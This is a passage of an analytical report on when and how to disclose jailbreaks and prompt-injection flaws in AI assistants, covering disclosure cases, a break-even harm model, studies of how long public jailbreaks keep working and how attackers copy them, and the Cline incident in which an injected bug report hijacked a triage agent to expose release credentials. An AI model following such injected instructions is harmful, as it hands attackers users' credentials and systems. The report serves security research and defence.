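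Mukhopadhyay defends the timing by saying that the safety community gains more from a prompt, well-documented disclosure than from a comprehensive study six months later. That may well be right, but it only addresses whether to delay publication to test more models. It does not explain why the three companies could not have had another month to respond without the study being expanded.

The public version of *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) covers the methods, the scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts, with neutral placeholders for anything that could help someone build a working tool. Affected vendors and peer reviewers can get the full transcripts in confidence, along with a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the archive that would no longer match if anyone altered the files. An auditor can use the code to confirm later that the vendor and the reviewers received the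 same evidence, which would help if a vendor claimed that the report had been vague.

Under this arrangement, the assistant's customers and the makers of other assistants that Schwarz did not test learn how the weakness works but cannot easily check whether their own systems have it. Schwarz's approach therefore works best when the vendor acts on the report, and it leaves the finder few other options when the vendor does not.

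A survey of attacks needs less secrecy because its sources are already public. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes how attacks work without reproducing prompts or code. It argues that a clear overview helps defenders more than it helps attackers, who would read several dozen papers anyway. This overlooks attackers who would not read that much and would be saved a lot of work, but leaving out the prompts and code limits what they can do with the overview. The survey also suggests that researchers consider contacting vendors before releasing new attacks, particularly those that also work on commercial models.

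Another approach is to base the timing of publication on a flaw's severity. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 attacks from online forums and scored each out of 100. Its policy was to tell the vendor within 48 hours about any attack that scored 80 or more, and to keep the flaw private for 90 days. No attack scored above 47, so the policy never applied.

The principle is sound, because vendors and finders have limited time and most jailbreaks do not warrant an embargo. But the formula would have undermined it by giving equal weight to potential harm, technical sophistication, and how widely people have adopted the attack. With weights of 0.33 each, a flaw that received the maximum for harm and sophistication but that nobody else knew about would score only 66. It could reach 80 only after people had begun to share it, when an embargo does the least good.

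### Does private reporting mislead users?

Michael Bargury, a cofounder of the AI security company Zenity, objects to reporting each prompt injection privately. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he starts from the premise that vendors can't fix prompt injection. They can block a particular prompt, but another that works will turn up, often the same day. If the vendor calls the vulnerability fixed, customers relax, even though an attacker who takes over their assistant can still do anything the assistant can do for them.

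On this view, a successful injection shows a trade-off that the vendor has made between power and risk. Organisations can't judge that trade-off without vivid examples, and vendors won't hold back powerful features without public scrutiny. Bargury would reserve private reports for mistakes in an assistant's architecture, and treat individual prompts like malware. Security teams share new malware, "or rather its hash", as soon as possible, instead of reporting each piece to Microsoft or Apple and waiting for a fix.

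The record of fixes supports much of this. A customer who read only that OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak, or that Perplexity had fixed the flaw in Comet, would have felt safer than the facts justified.

This is a strong reason to tell users about this class of flaw immediately. A useful warning might say that a stranger's email can make the assistant send private files elsewhere, and that blocking one such email will not stop others from working. The warning would not include a working attack, and there is no complete fix to wait for.

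Publishing a working attack needs further justification, because the comparison with malware doesn't support it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Security software can use it to recognise the file, but nobody can run the hash or rebuild the malware from it. Prompts have no good equivalent, because changing one word of a prompt changes its hash, and the readable text is itself the attack. Applied strictly, the comparison suggests publishing the signs and effects of an injection widely but sharing its text only with people who build or test defences.

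Bargury could reply that publishing a prompt hardly helps attackers if new ones are so easy to find. This is probably true of skilled attackers, as the adaptive attacks that beat 12 published defences in 2025 suggest, but it is less true of people who can only copy what others have written. Schneier had these people in mind when he described the jump in danger after someone releases an easy-to-use tool.

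Researchers can also demonstrate an attack vividly without giving others the means to reuse it. A video of an assistant opening the windows of a flat makes the risk clear to a customer, and the attack text adds little. The text matters more when a vendor plays down an attack, as Google did with Gemini, because an outside tester who has it can settle the question, but the text doesn't need to be public for that.

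Architectural mistakes are harder to separate from mere prompts than Bargury suggests. ShadowLeak needed both a specially worded email and a route for data to leave OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could close that route. By Bargury's reasoning, someone who finds such a flaw should report it privately. The same is largely true of EchoLeak, so the exception for architectural mistakes covers some of the most serious cases.

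The argument works best for a new wording that gets past a filter but exploits no new route or permission. A 90-day embargo on such a wording would achieve very little. Telling the vendor on the day of publication would still let it block the simplest copies of the attack.

### The choices behind a publication date

These practices differ in when researchers publish, how much detail they include, who receives the withheld material, and whether a fix has to come first. Researchers can combine these choices in many ways, as the table shows.

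| Case | Date | What stayed private | Who could get more | Fix required first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, ChatGPT's training text | 90 days after the report | Very little | OpenAI received an early draft | No |
| Carlini and colleagues, part of a model | After about 90 days and both vendors' changes | The size of GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | Unclear, as the fix and the deadline nearly coincided |
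| *Can't Hide Behind the API* | More than a month after notice | Copied models and training code | Researchers on request | No |
| Zou and colleagues, automated jailbreaks | Days after notice | Very little | Nobody | No |
| Rehberger, "Month of AI Bugs" | August 2025, after private reports | Varied by report | The vendors | No |
| Schwarz, cross-stage flaws | After contacting vendors | Full transcripts and high-risk details | Affected vendors and peer reviewers | No |
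| Owiredu-Ashley, ADVERSA | No notice | Successful prompts and two test goals | Researchers on request | No |
| Mukhopadhyay, PAST2HARM | After notice, with no fix confirmed | Most images | Vetted researchers | No |

Almost none of the researchers in the table made publication depend on a fix. That may be partly because they did not expect a complete one, and partly because promising to wait for one gives the vendor control of the date. Carlini and colleagues came closest, with a flaw that vendors could largely fix by restricting one combination of options.

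Holding back detail can make up for a shorter wait. *Can't Hide Behind the API* gave about a month's notice and withheld its code, while Nasr and colleagues waited three months and then published nearly everything. On the agreed date, a researcher who isn't sure a fix will hold can also describe only the attack's effect, then release the working attack later or never.

Restricting the audience is hard because someone has to decide who qualifies. Schwarz limits access to affected vendors and reviewers already bound by confidentiality. Owiredu-Ashley offers summaries of the withheld goals to "verified AI safety researchers" but does not explain how the verification works, which leaves one independent researcher to assess strangers by email.

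## Do public demonstrations help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing a demonstration usually helps defenders if the vendor has already fixed the flaw on its own servers. If the flaw is still open, publication tends to help attackers more, unless it prompts a fix within days or gives users a good way to protect themselves. Nobody appears to have measured this balance directly for AI assistants, so this answer rests on a simple calculation, older research on ordinary software, and studies of how people share and copy attacks on language models.

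### What publication changes

Publishing a flaw can push the vendor to act, because customers and journalists learn about it. Users can add to the pressure by complaining or cancelling their subscriptions.

Publication can also warn users. They can disconnect a mailbox from the assistant to avoid a prompt injection, but they can't take a similar step against a jailbreak. A warning protects only the people who hear it, and most users of a popular assistant don't read security research.

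Other vendors can also learn from a demonstration, though they don't always act on it. When FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026, every weakness it found was to a known class of attack that already had a defence. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attacker could break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but the same attacks failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Users can't install the missing defence themselves, but if somebody publishes the comparison, they can switch to a vendor that has it.

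Researchers need published attacks to test defences. Peng and colleagues, for example, used known jailbreak strategies to show how quickly a classifier could learn to block them. Users benefit only once a vendor adopts the results.

Publication also helps attackers. It gives skilled attackers a method, gives others a text to copy, and shows where to look for variants that the first fix may miss. Disconnecting a mailbox from the assistant protects its owner against all of these attacks, whatever their wording, while a filter that recognises the published text stops only close copies.

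### A break-even rule

Suppose a finder has to decide today whether to publish a flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed. If the finder stays silent, the flaw will stay open for another *w* days. The probability that an attacker already knows about it is *p*, and such an attacker would do *a* units of harm each day. The expected harm from silence is therefore *p* × *a* × *w*.

If the finder publishes, more attackers learn about the flaw, and the daily harm becomes *b*. It lasts for the *d* days the vendor then takes to fix the flaw. Publishing reduces harm when

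*b* × *d* < *p* × *a* × *w*

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that there is a 20% chance that an attacker knows about the flaw and would take over 10 mailboxes a day. Over 90 days without publication, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 × 90 = 180 mailboxes. If attackers would take over 50 a day after publication, they would reach 180 in 3.6 days, so publishing is better only if the vendor fixes the flaw sooner than that.

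The result depends heavily on the values, as the table shows.

| Situation | *p* | *a* | *w* | *b* | Break-even time for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.2 | 10 | 90 | 50 | 3.6 days |
| An attacker certainly knows | 1 | 10 | 90 | 50 | 18 days |
| The vendor would have finished in 10 days anyway | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 50 | About 10 hours |
| The finder publishes a warning without the method | 0.2 | 10 | 90 | 4 | 45 days |

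The second row shows why CERT/CC and Microsoft allow earlier disclosure when attacks are already under way. The last row is based on the assumption that a vague warning only doubles the expected daily harm, from 2 mailboxes to 4. If that is roughly right, withholding the method gives the vendor much more time than any plausible change in the other values would.

Under this rule, the vendor in the first example must finish the repair in 4% of the time it would otherwise have taken for publication to help. If publication doesn't speed up the repair, *d* equals *w*, and publishing helps only if *b* is smaller than *p* × *a*. Users would then have to protect themselves so well that harm falls even though more attackers know about the flaw.

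A game-theory paper, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, reaches a related conclusion, that disclosing flaws through updates can be a vendor's best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. In this report's terms, *p* is high when searching takes little effort. Looking for jailbreaks takes an account and some patience, while a professional team needed about three months to find the EchoLeak chain.

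The rule treats *p* as fixed, although the chance that somebody else finds the flaw grows the longer it goes unpublished. It also ignores harm after a fix is released, but the fix may be partial or, for a coding agent on a user's laptop, may not take effect until the user installs it. If other assistants have the same flaw, publication harms their users too, and their vendors may be slower to fix it. Averages also hide rare disasters. A jailbreak that is very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon could still be more dangerous than one that helps thousands of people write spam.

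The largest difficulty is that the finder doesn't know any of the five values. The vendor can estimate some of them from its records of past requests, but it has an interest in reporting a low *p*.

### Why a deadline can help when publication would hurt

Someone who finds a flaw can be right to set a deadline for publishing it, even if publishing on that date would do more harm than good. Most of the deadline's benefit comes before it arrives, because a vendor that wants to avoid the publicity has a reason to fix the flaw early.

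Suppose the expected harm is still 2 mailboxes a day before publication and 50 a day afterwards. Without a deadline, the vendor takes 90 days to fix the flaw, and the total harm is 180 mailboxes. With a 30-day deadline, suppose the vendor usually finishes on day 28, which brings the total to 56. One time in 20, the vendor misses the deadline, the finder publishes on day 30, and the fix comes 10 days later, so the total is 560. The average with the deadline is about 81 mailboxes, less than half the harm without it.

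In the failed case, waiting another 10 days would have left 20 mailboxes compromised, while publishing led to 500. The finder therefore has a good reason to delay publication each time, and a vendor that expects this has no reason to hurry. A fixed policy helps because the finder no longer decides case by case. A short grace period with a firm end, such as Project Zero's 14 days, avoids some of the most needlessly harmful publications without making the deadline meaningless.

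With these values, the advantage disappears once vendors miss about one deadline in four. This is a serious problem for deadlines on jailbreaks, which a vendor may be unable to fix completely by any date.

### The evidence from ordinary software

Economists studied this question in the 2000s, when vendors shipped patches and users had to install them. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, 2008) presents a mathematical model in which a body like CERT/CC chooses how long to keep a flaw private, and the vendor then chooses when to release a patch. In the model, the vendor usually patches later than would be best for society, and CERT/CC does better by shortening the private period. Giving the vendor more time does not always produce a better patch.

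Arora, Telang and Xu also considered workarounds, which are comparable to disconnecting a mailbox from an assistant. When some users can protect themselves this way, it is best to keep the flaw private for less time. But total harm can rise, because users who can't apply the workaround remain exposed. The same would happen with an assistant if security staff at large companies read the warning and ordinary subscribers did not.

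The model assumes that vendors respond to disclosure. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear on a given day. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws.

This is good evidence that disclosure speeds up repairs, but the speed-up is often smaller than the break-even rule requires. If the daily chance of a patch were constant, multiplying it by 2.5 would cut an expected wait from 90 days to 36. In the invented example, the vendor had only 3.6 days. The finding is therefore better evidence for threatening to publish than for publishing early. It is also observational, so flaws that became public before a patch may have differed from the others in ways the researchers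 could not observe.

Whether disclosure helps defenders also depends on how it affects the number of attacks. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used data from honeypots, decoy computers that record the attacks they receive. On average, flaws that were public and patched attracted more attacks than either secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. Patching a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, probably because attackers could use the patch to find the flaw, while patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

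That spike matters much less for a hosted assistant. Attackers benefit from studying a software patch because many computers still lack it. When OpenAI changes ChatGPT on its own servers, outsiders can't inspect the change and no user is left on the old version. Publishing a flaw after a complete server-side fix therefore mainly endangers users of other assistants that share it.

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched security data from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that had not yet been disclosed. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

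Both sides of the disclosure debate can use these figures. Nearly a year of secret attacks is a strong argument against assuming that silence is safe. But if *b* were 100,000 times *a*, publication would reduce harm only if the vendor fixed the flaw in less than five minutes, even if an attacker was certain to know about it already. That ratio is too extreme to apply directly, because 100,000 was the maximum and counts attacks rather than harm, and the secret attacks may have had more valuable targets. The researchers also looked only for flaws that attackers had used, so the 18 cases can't show how often attackers know about a typical secret flaw.

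In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared flaws that became public immediately with flaws that finders first reported through a more limited channel. They found that immediate publication made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the firms in their data. Together, the software studies favour private reporting with a deadline over both permanent silence and immediate publication.

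### Does AI favour attackers more?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers had imported ideas from the debate about software flaws. Disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but they warned that this "cannot be assumed for AI research". The balance between attack and defence depends, among other things, on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the knowledge on their own. Different fields can therefore need different publication policies.

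They were writing about AI research in general, almost three years before ChatGPT. A paper on generating convincing fake text, for instance, may help people who want to deceive others, and no software update can protect the people who read that text. A flaw in a hosted assistant is different because the company that controls the product can change it for everyone.

Defenders have a bigger advantage with some of these flaws than with flaws in ordinary software, because the vendor can fix them without users installing anything. OpenAI could close ShadowLeak's route out of its servers this way. Jailbreaks are closer to the problem that Shevlane and Dafoe described. An attacker may need no technical skill to use one, and the vendor may only be able to make it work less often. How much that favours attackers depends partly on how long a published jailbreak keeps working.

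### How long public jailbreaks keep working

The most detailed study of public jailbreaks, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covers 1,405 prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites during ChatGPT's first year, from December 2022 to December 2023. The researchers grouped similar prompts into 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and people shared these for an average of 42 days, compared with 208 days for the larger families.

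These periods measure how long people shared the jailbreaks, which may differ from how long the jailbreaks worked. People may keep posting a jailbreak after the vendor has blocked it, or abandon one that still works. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective jailbreaks spread further and inspire more variants, which would explain why the large families lasted longer. They also found five prompts that succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

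OpenAI's updates clearly made published jailbreaks less effective. After the update of 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks tested worked less than 10% of the time. But small changes in wording raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 47.7% to 51.7% when 1% of the text was reworded, to 77.8% at 5%, and to 85.7% at 10%. OpenAI had evidently weakened the published texts much more than the methods behind them.

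Two other early studies also found that updates weakened fixed jailbreak texts more than methods that produce new ones. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested three versions of ChatGPT from 2023. Handwritten jailbreaks became less effective with the updates, while the success rate of a program that wrote a new jailbreak for each request stayed above 80%. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) retested a range of attacks every two weeks. After an update to GPT-3.5 in February, every attack became less effective except PAIR, which rewrites its prompts in response to the model's answers. Results on GPT-4 changed less.

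Old jailbreaks have lost much more of their effectiveness since then. 0DIN, a company that pays for reports of AI flaws, tests its catalogue of known jailbreaks on new models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 test ended early when Anthropic suspended access, so 11 is a minimum. The counts are harder to interpret without the size of the catalogue. 0DIN also sells a scanner for this kind of testing.

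Other tests of recent models fit this trend, with one important exception. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that a family of fixed disguises for harmful requests almost never worked on either model. Attacks that adapted or used persuasion accounted for 94% of the successes against Opus 4.8 and 97% against Fable 5. But a new release can apparently undo some of the progress. On the two kinds of attack that all the tested models faced, attacks succeeded 8.19% of the time against the newer Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% against Fable 5.

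In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies says that Davies's team broke one model in about 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours. These times are a rough measure of effort, but they suggest that someone who only copies attacks may succeed against the first model and give up on the second.

Published success rates can also exaggerate how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published methods on 12 models and counted an attempt as successful only if the answer fully met the original harmful request. Newer models generally resisted better. Some methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported, because rewording had changed the aim of the requests and the models' answers no longer provided what the attacker wanted.

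None of these studies followed a jailbreak from publication until it stopped working on a hosted assistant. They compared model versions or recorded how long people kept sharing a text, so there is no measured lifespan to use as *d* for jailbreaks. The evidence does support treating exact prompts differently from descriptions of the methods behind them, since an exact prompt is likely to lose its value at the next update, while a description of the method can remain useful for much longer.

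### How people copy attacks

Online communities do some of an attacker's testing. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that let users vote on whether a jailbreak worked and put the most popular at the top from early 2023 to 2024. A newcomer did not have to understand why a prompt worked or try dozens of bad ones first.

Shen and colleagues found that 79% of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, while 28 accounts kept refining them for more than 100 days. Jailbreaks reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection.

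That request suggests that these attackers expected publication to help the vendor more than it helped them. They already had the jailbreak, so they would gain nothing from wider sharing, and the vendor would fix it sooner.

Many public attacks rarely work on current products. In 2025, Gasmi and colleagues tested 198 attacks from online communities on nine commercial models. Attacks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from GitHub 1.3%. The test covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether the attacks worked better when people first posted them.

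The game Tensor Trust provides a better measurement of copying. Players write instructions for a language model that guards their virtual bank account, and try to trick the models guarding other accounts. Each player can read every attack against their own account and see whether it worked. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. It compared the attacks each player received with attacks circulating among similar players at the same time but never reaching that player.

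Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of the matched attacks they had not received. Over two weeks, 81% of the reuse happened on the first day. Players reused only 0.72% of failed attacks. They also mostly ignored near misses, in which the model's answer began as if the attack had worked but the game counted it as a failure.

The same attacks also helped players defend themselves. When players returned within a week of a breach, it led them to change their defences in 78% of cases. The success rate of related attacks against these players then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. Copying came mainly from people who were already attacking, and few newcomers seemed to become attackers because of the record of past attacks.

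The 10% figure can't be applied to real assistants. The game rewarded attacks, involved no lawbreaking and mostly used GPT-3.5. More importantly, each Tensor Trust player could rewrite their own defences after reading an attack, which users of a hosted assistant can't do. If the full text of an attack is published, those users can copy it but can do little to fix the flaw. A private report gives the text to the only party able to change the assistant.

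Chen and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, describing the technique without the full text. The description would have to be fairly vague, because AI agents can rebuild some attacks from a paper's text alone. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents turned 30 published jailbreak papers into working programs, in 28 minutes on average. The agents had the original code for 22 of the attacks and only the paper's text for the other eight. Across all 30, the programs' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

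Withholding the code from a detailed paper may therefore delay a capable attacker by less than an hour. The system also helps defenders, because a vendor can use it to quickly test a new attack on its own models. But the vendor could have received the details privately, while the attacker needed the published paper.

### An attack copied from a researcher's test

In 2026, an attacker copied Adnan Khan's demonstration of a security flaw in Cline, an open-source coding agent, before Khan meant to publish it. Cline's developers had set up a Claude-based agent to sort incoming bug reports. Khan found that a bug report containing a prompt injection could take over this agent and ultimately expose the credentials for releasing new versions of Cline. An attacker could have used those credentials to send malware to millions of developers who use Cline.

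According to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January, tried three more times to reach the company, and published on 9 February after 39 days without a substantive reply. Cline's developers removed the vulnerable workflow the same day, about half an hour after publication according to Michael Bargury's reconstruction. Cline later admitted that its response time had been unacceptable.

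By then an attacker had already got in. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the attack to 28 January, 12 days before Khan's article. Khan had tested the flaw on a public copy of Cline's code, where the attacker apparently found the tests and reused their wording. Khan also saw signs that an intruder had used a tool Khan had released earlier, which automates a later stage of such attacks.

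The harm came after publication. An anonymous person emailed Khan on 10 February claiming to have working credentials, and Khan passed this on to Cline. Cline replied that it had replaced all the credentials, but it had deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the remaining credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline, which stayed available for about eight hours and installed another AI agent on users' machines. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* attributes the release to an unknown actor and notes that Cline called the added program non-malicious. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration.

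The theft happened before Khan's article was published, so the article did not cause it. Publication reduced the danger by getting the workflow removed within an hour, and further silence would have left it open to someone with worse intentions. But Khan's public test copy probably gave the attacker the method while Cline's users had no warning. Using a private copy would have avoided that with almost no extra effort.

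There seems to be no public record of a similar chain from a published demonstration to harm to users of ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft 365 Copilot. This is only weak evidence that such demonstrations are safe, because victims may not notice a successful prompt injection and the vendor has most of the records that would reveal it. Vendors could measure the effect by counting how often a published attack, or a close variant, appeared on their servers in the month before publication and the month after. That would give finders a first real estimate of *a* and *b*.

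## Why are software deadlines falling to 30 days, and does the reasoning hold for assistants?

In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic, two prominent finders of ordinary software flaws, announced a move to 30 days because they concluded that waiting 90 days is now too dangerous. Both argue that AI models have made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the wait. Project Zero adds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. Nobody has measured how much publication adds to attacks on assistants.

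The argument about rediscovery may well apply to AI assistants, though the figures needed to check it aren't public. The argument about fixes applies to coding agents on users' machines, but barely to chatbots that run on the vendor's servers.

### Project Zero's fixed dates

Under the policy of 13 November 2026, Project Zero publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Under the old "90+30" rule, a fix affected the publication date. The 90-day period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

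| Vendor's fix | Published under 90+30 | From November 2026 | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| None | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

For now, a vendor that fixes a flaw before day 60 gets a longer quiet period than it used to. From 2028, the 30 days will have to cover both the repair and its installation, so a fix on day 20 will leave users ten days to install it.

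Silvanovich argues that language models help attackers find flaws faster and work out what a patch repairs. Project Zero now assumes that analyzing a patch takes attackers no time, which Silvanovich calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model". On that assumption, the old 30 days of silence after a fix only gave users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. A fixed date needs no negotiation, and software can apply it automatically.

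A few exceptions remain. If attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero publishes after seven days. It can publish at once if someone else has made the details public, and earlier than planned if the vendor asks. It may also delay publication that would cause harm on a very large scale, but it has made only five exceptions in 12 years, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

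Project Zero no longer gives vendors a 14-day grace period for nearly finished fixes, so it will sometimes publish a flaw two days before the patch is released. An automatic extension would avoid negotiations with vendors, but if every vendor could claim it, it would just be a longer deadline.

Vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also worried that engineers might fix flaws with deadlines before more dangerous ones without, and that vendors that could not possibly meet the deadline might stop trying. Cutting the window in stages deals reasonably well with the first and last worries. It does little about the second, because engineers will still fix reports with deadlines first. Project Zero hopes that vendors will eventually be able to fix every report quickly, which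 would remove the problem, but that depends on how many reports arrive.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans

Anthropic announced its change three days later, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90 days for all. If a maintainer (someone who looks after an open-source project) does not respond, Anthropic will aim to turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days.

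These dates are more flexible than Project Zero's. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic can allow longer for exceptionally complex repairs. It also agrees on a separate timeline when a repair requires changing a technical standard. For flaws that attackers are already using, the limit is seven days, with a possible extension of seven more.

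Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about when to publish the full technical details of a flaw after it is fixed. Anthropic will generally still wait 30 days after a patch, so that users have time to install it. Project Zero considers that secrecy an illusion, and it probably is against a skilled attacker who has picked out the right patch. But vendors release thousands of patches, and less skilled attackers can learn from a detailed article which one is worth their time and how to exploit the flaw it fixes. A short delay still seems useful against them.

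Anthropic also admitted that it had not published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier. It gave the maintainers affected another 30 days. Maintainers could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic will enforce a 30-day deadline.

OpenAI has not set a number. It has had a policy for reporting flaws in other companies' software since June 2025, when it announced the policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). In October 2026 it proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws in widely used software, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out:

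1. The maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many users, such as hosting companies, get an early warning.
3. Governments join the response.
4. The maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is out, everyone helps users install it.

The people running this process would revisit the timetable if the flaw leaked or attackers started using it. OpenAI asked maintainers and researchers how long the disclosure window should be.

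All three companies' rules cover flaws they find in software, mostly other people's. Anthropic gives the maintainers of an open-source library 30 days when it finds a serious flaw, but its policy generally excludes reports about its own products. It asks outsiders who find a serious flaw in Claude to wait for its written permission before publishing, and it promises no date for a fix. Google is more consistent in this respect, because Project Zero also applies its deadline to Google's products.

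The rules for libraries and for Claude could reasonably differ, since a library's users have to install a fix and Claude's users mostly don't. But if a flaw in a library is unlikely to stay secret for 90 days, Anthropic would need to explain why keeping a flaw in Claude secret is safer.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Rediscovery estimates varied widely even before language models could hunt for bugs. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) estimated that outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws behind a private stock of about 200 exploits within a year. *Taking Stock* (Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, 2017) counted duplicate discoveries among more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other software, and estimated a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% a year overall and 20% within 90 days for Android. The private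 stock probably contained flaws that were unusually hard to find, which would explain part of the gap.

The case for a shorter window depends on the daily chance of rediscovery. If that chance is a constant *r*, the probability that somebody else has found the flaw by day *n* is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

The table applies this to three invented rates.

| Daily chance | By day 30 | By day 60 | By day 90 |
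|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| 2% | 45% | 70% | 84% |
| 20% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

At the lowest rate, which is close to the old Android estimate of about 0.25% a day, a vendor that finishes on day 30 instead of day 90 lowers the chance of rediscovery by 11 percentage points. At 2% a day, it lowers the chance by 38 points, which is close to the maximum, reached at about 1.8% a day. At 20% a day, finishing earlier barely lowers the chance, because somebody will almost certainly have found the flaw within a month. A 30-day deadline therefore helps most when rediscovery is common but still takes weeks.

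It's hard to tell whether that is true today. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure, and neither does Project Zero. One bug hunter who reported a payment flaw to a company in April 2026 learned that ten other people had reported it since March. At that pace, roughly one report every four days, even a 30-day window would be far too long. But people write about the cases that surprise them, and this flaw was easy to exploit, so it is weak evidence of the typical rate.

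The best-documented case involves two flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. A researcher at the security company Calif reported them on 11 August 2026. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws. These discoveries were not all independent, because Calif found one of the flaws through Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI built with Trail of Bits to check open-source software. Wiz's discovery is the clearest case of rediscovery, since OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes it as independent.

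Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, wondered in April 2026 whether to treat every flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) also passed on a colleague's reply that these models are slow and expensive, and that anyone with enough time and money could always have found any flaw. This is a fair objection to calling rediscovery trivial, but it weakens as the models get cheaper.

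A constant daily rate is also unrealistic, because many people scan the same code within days of a new model's release. The risk probably jumps then and falls afterwards. A flaw that nobody reported before such a release could be much more exposed than one that several generations of models have missed.

Only some of the people who rediscover a flaw are attackers. If one in ten is, a 2% daily chance of rediscovery means a 0.2% daily chance that an attacker finds the flaw, which brings the risk back to 6% by day 30 and 16% by day 90. A shorter window reduces the risk only if the vendor finishes sooner. If it doesn't, publication on day 30 reveals the flaw to every attacker, when the chance of an attacker finding it would otherwise have been perhaps one in 20. Under the break-even rule, waiting is then usually better.

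### From a patch, or a rumour, to an attack

The evidence for faster exploits is more specific. In spring 2026, a researcher used an AI model to turn published fixes for React, a library for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes. The attack crashed a test site. Other attacks may take longer, since stealing data is harder than causing a crash, but many organisations need more than a few hours to install a patch.

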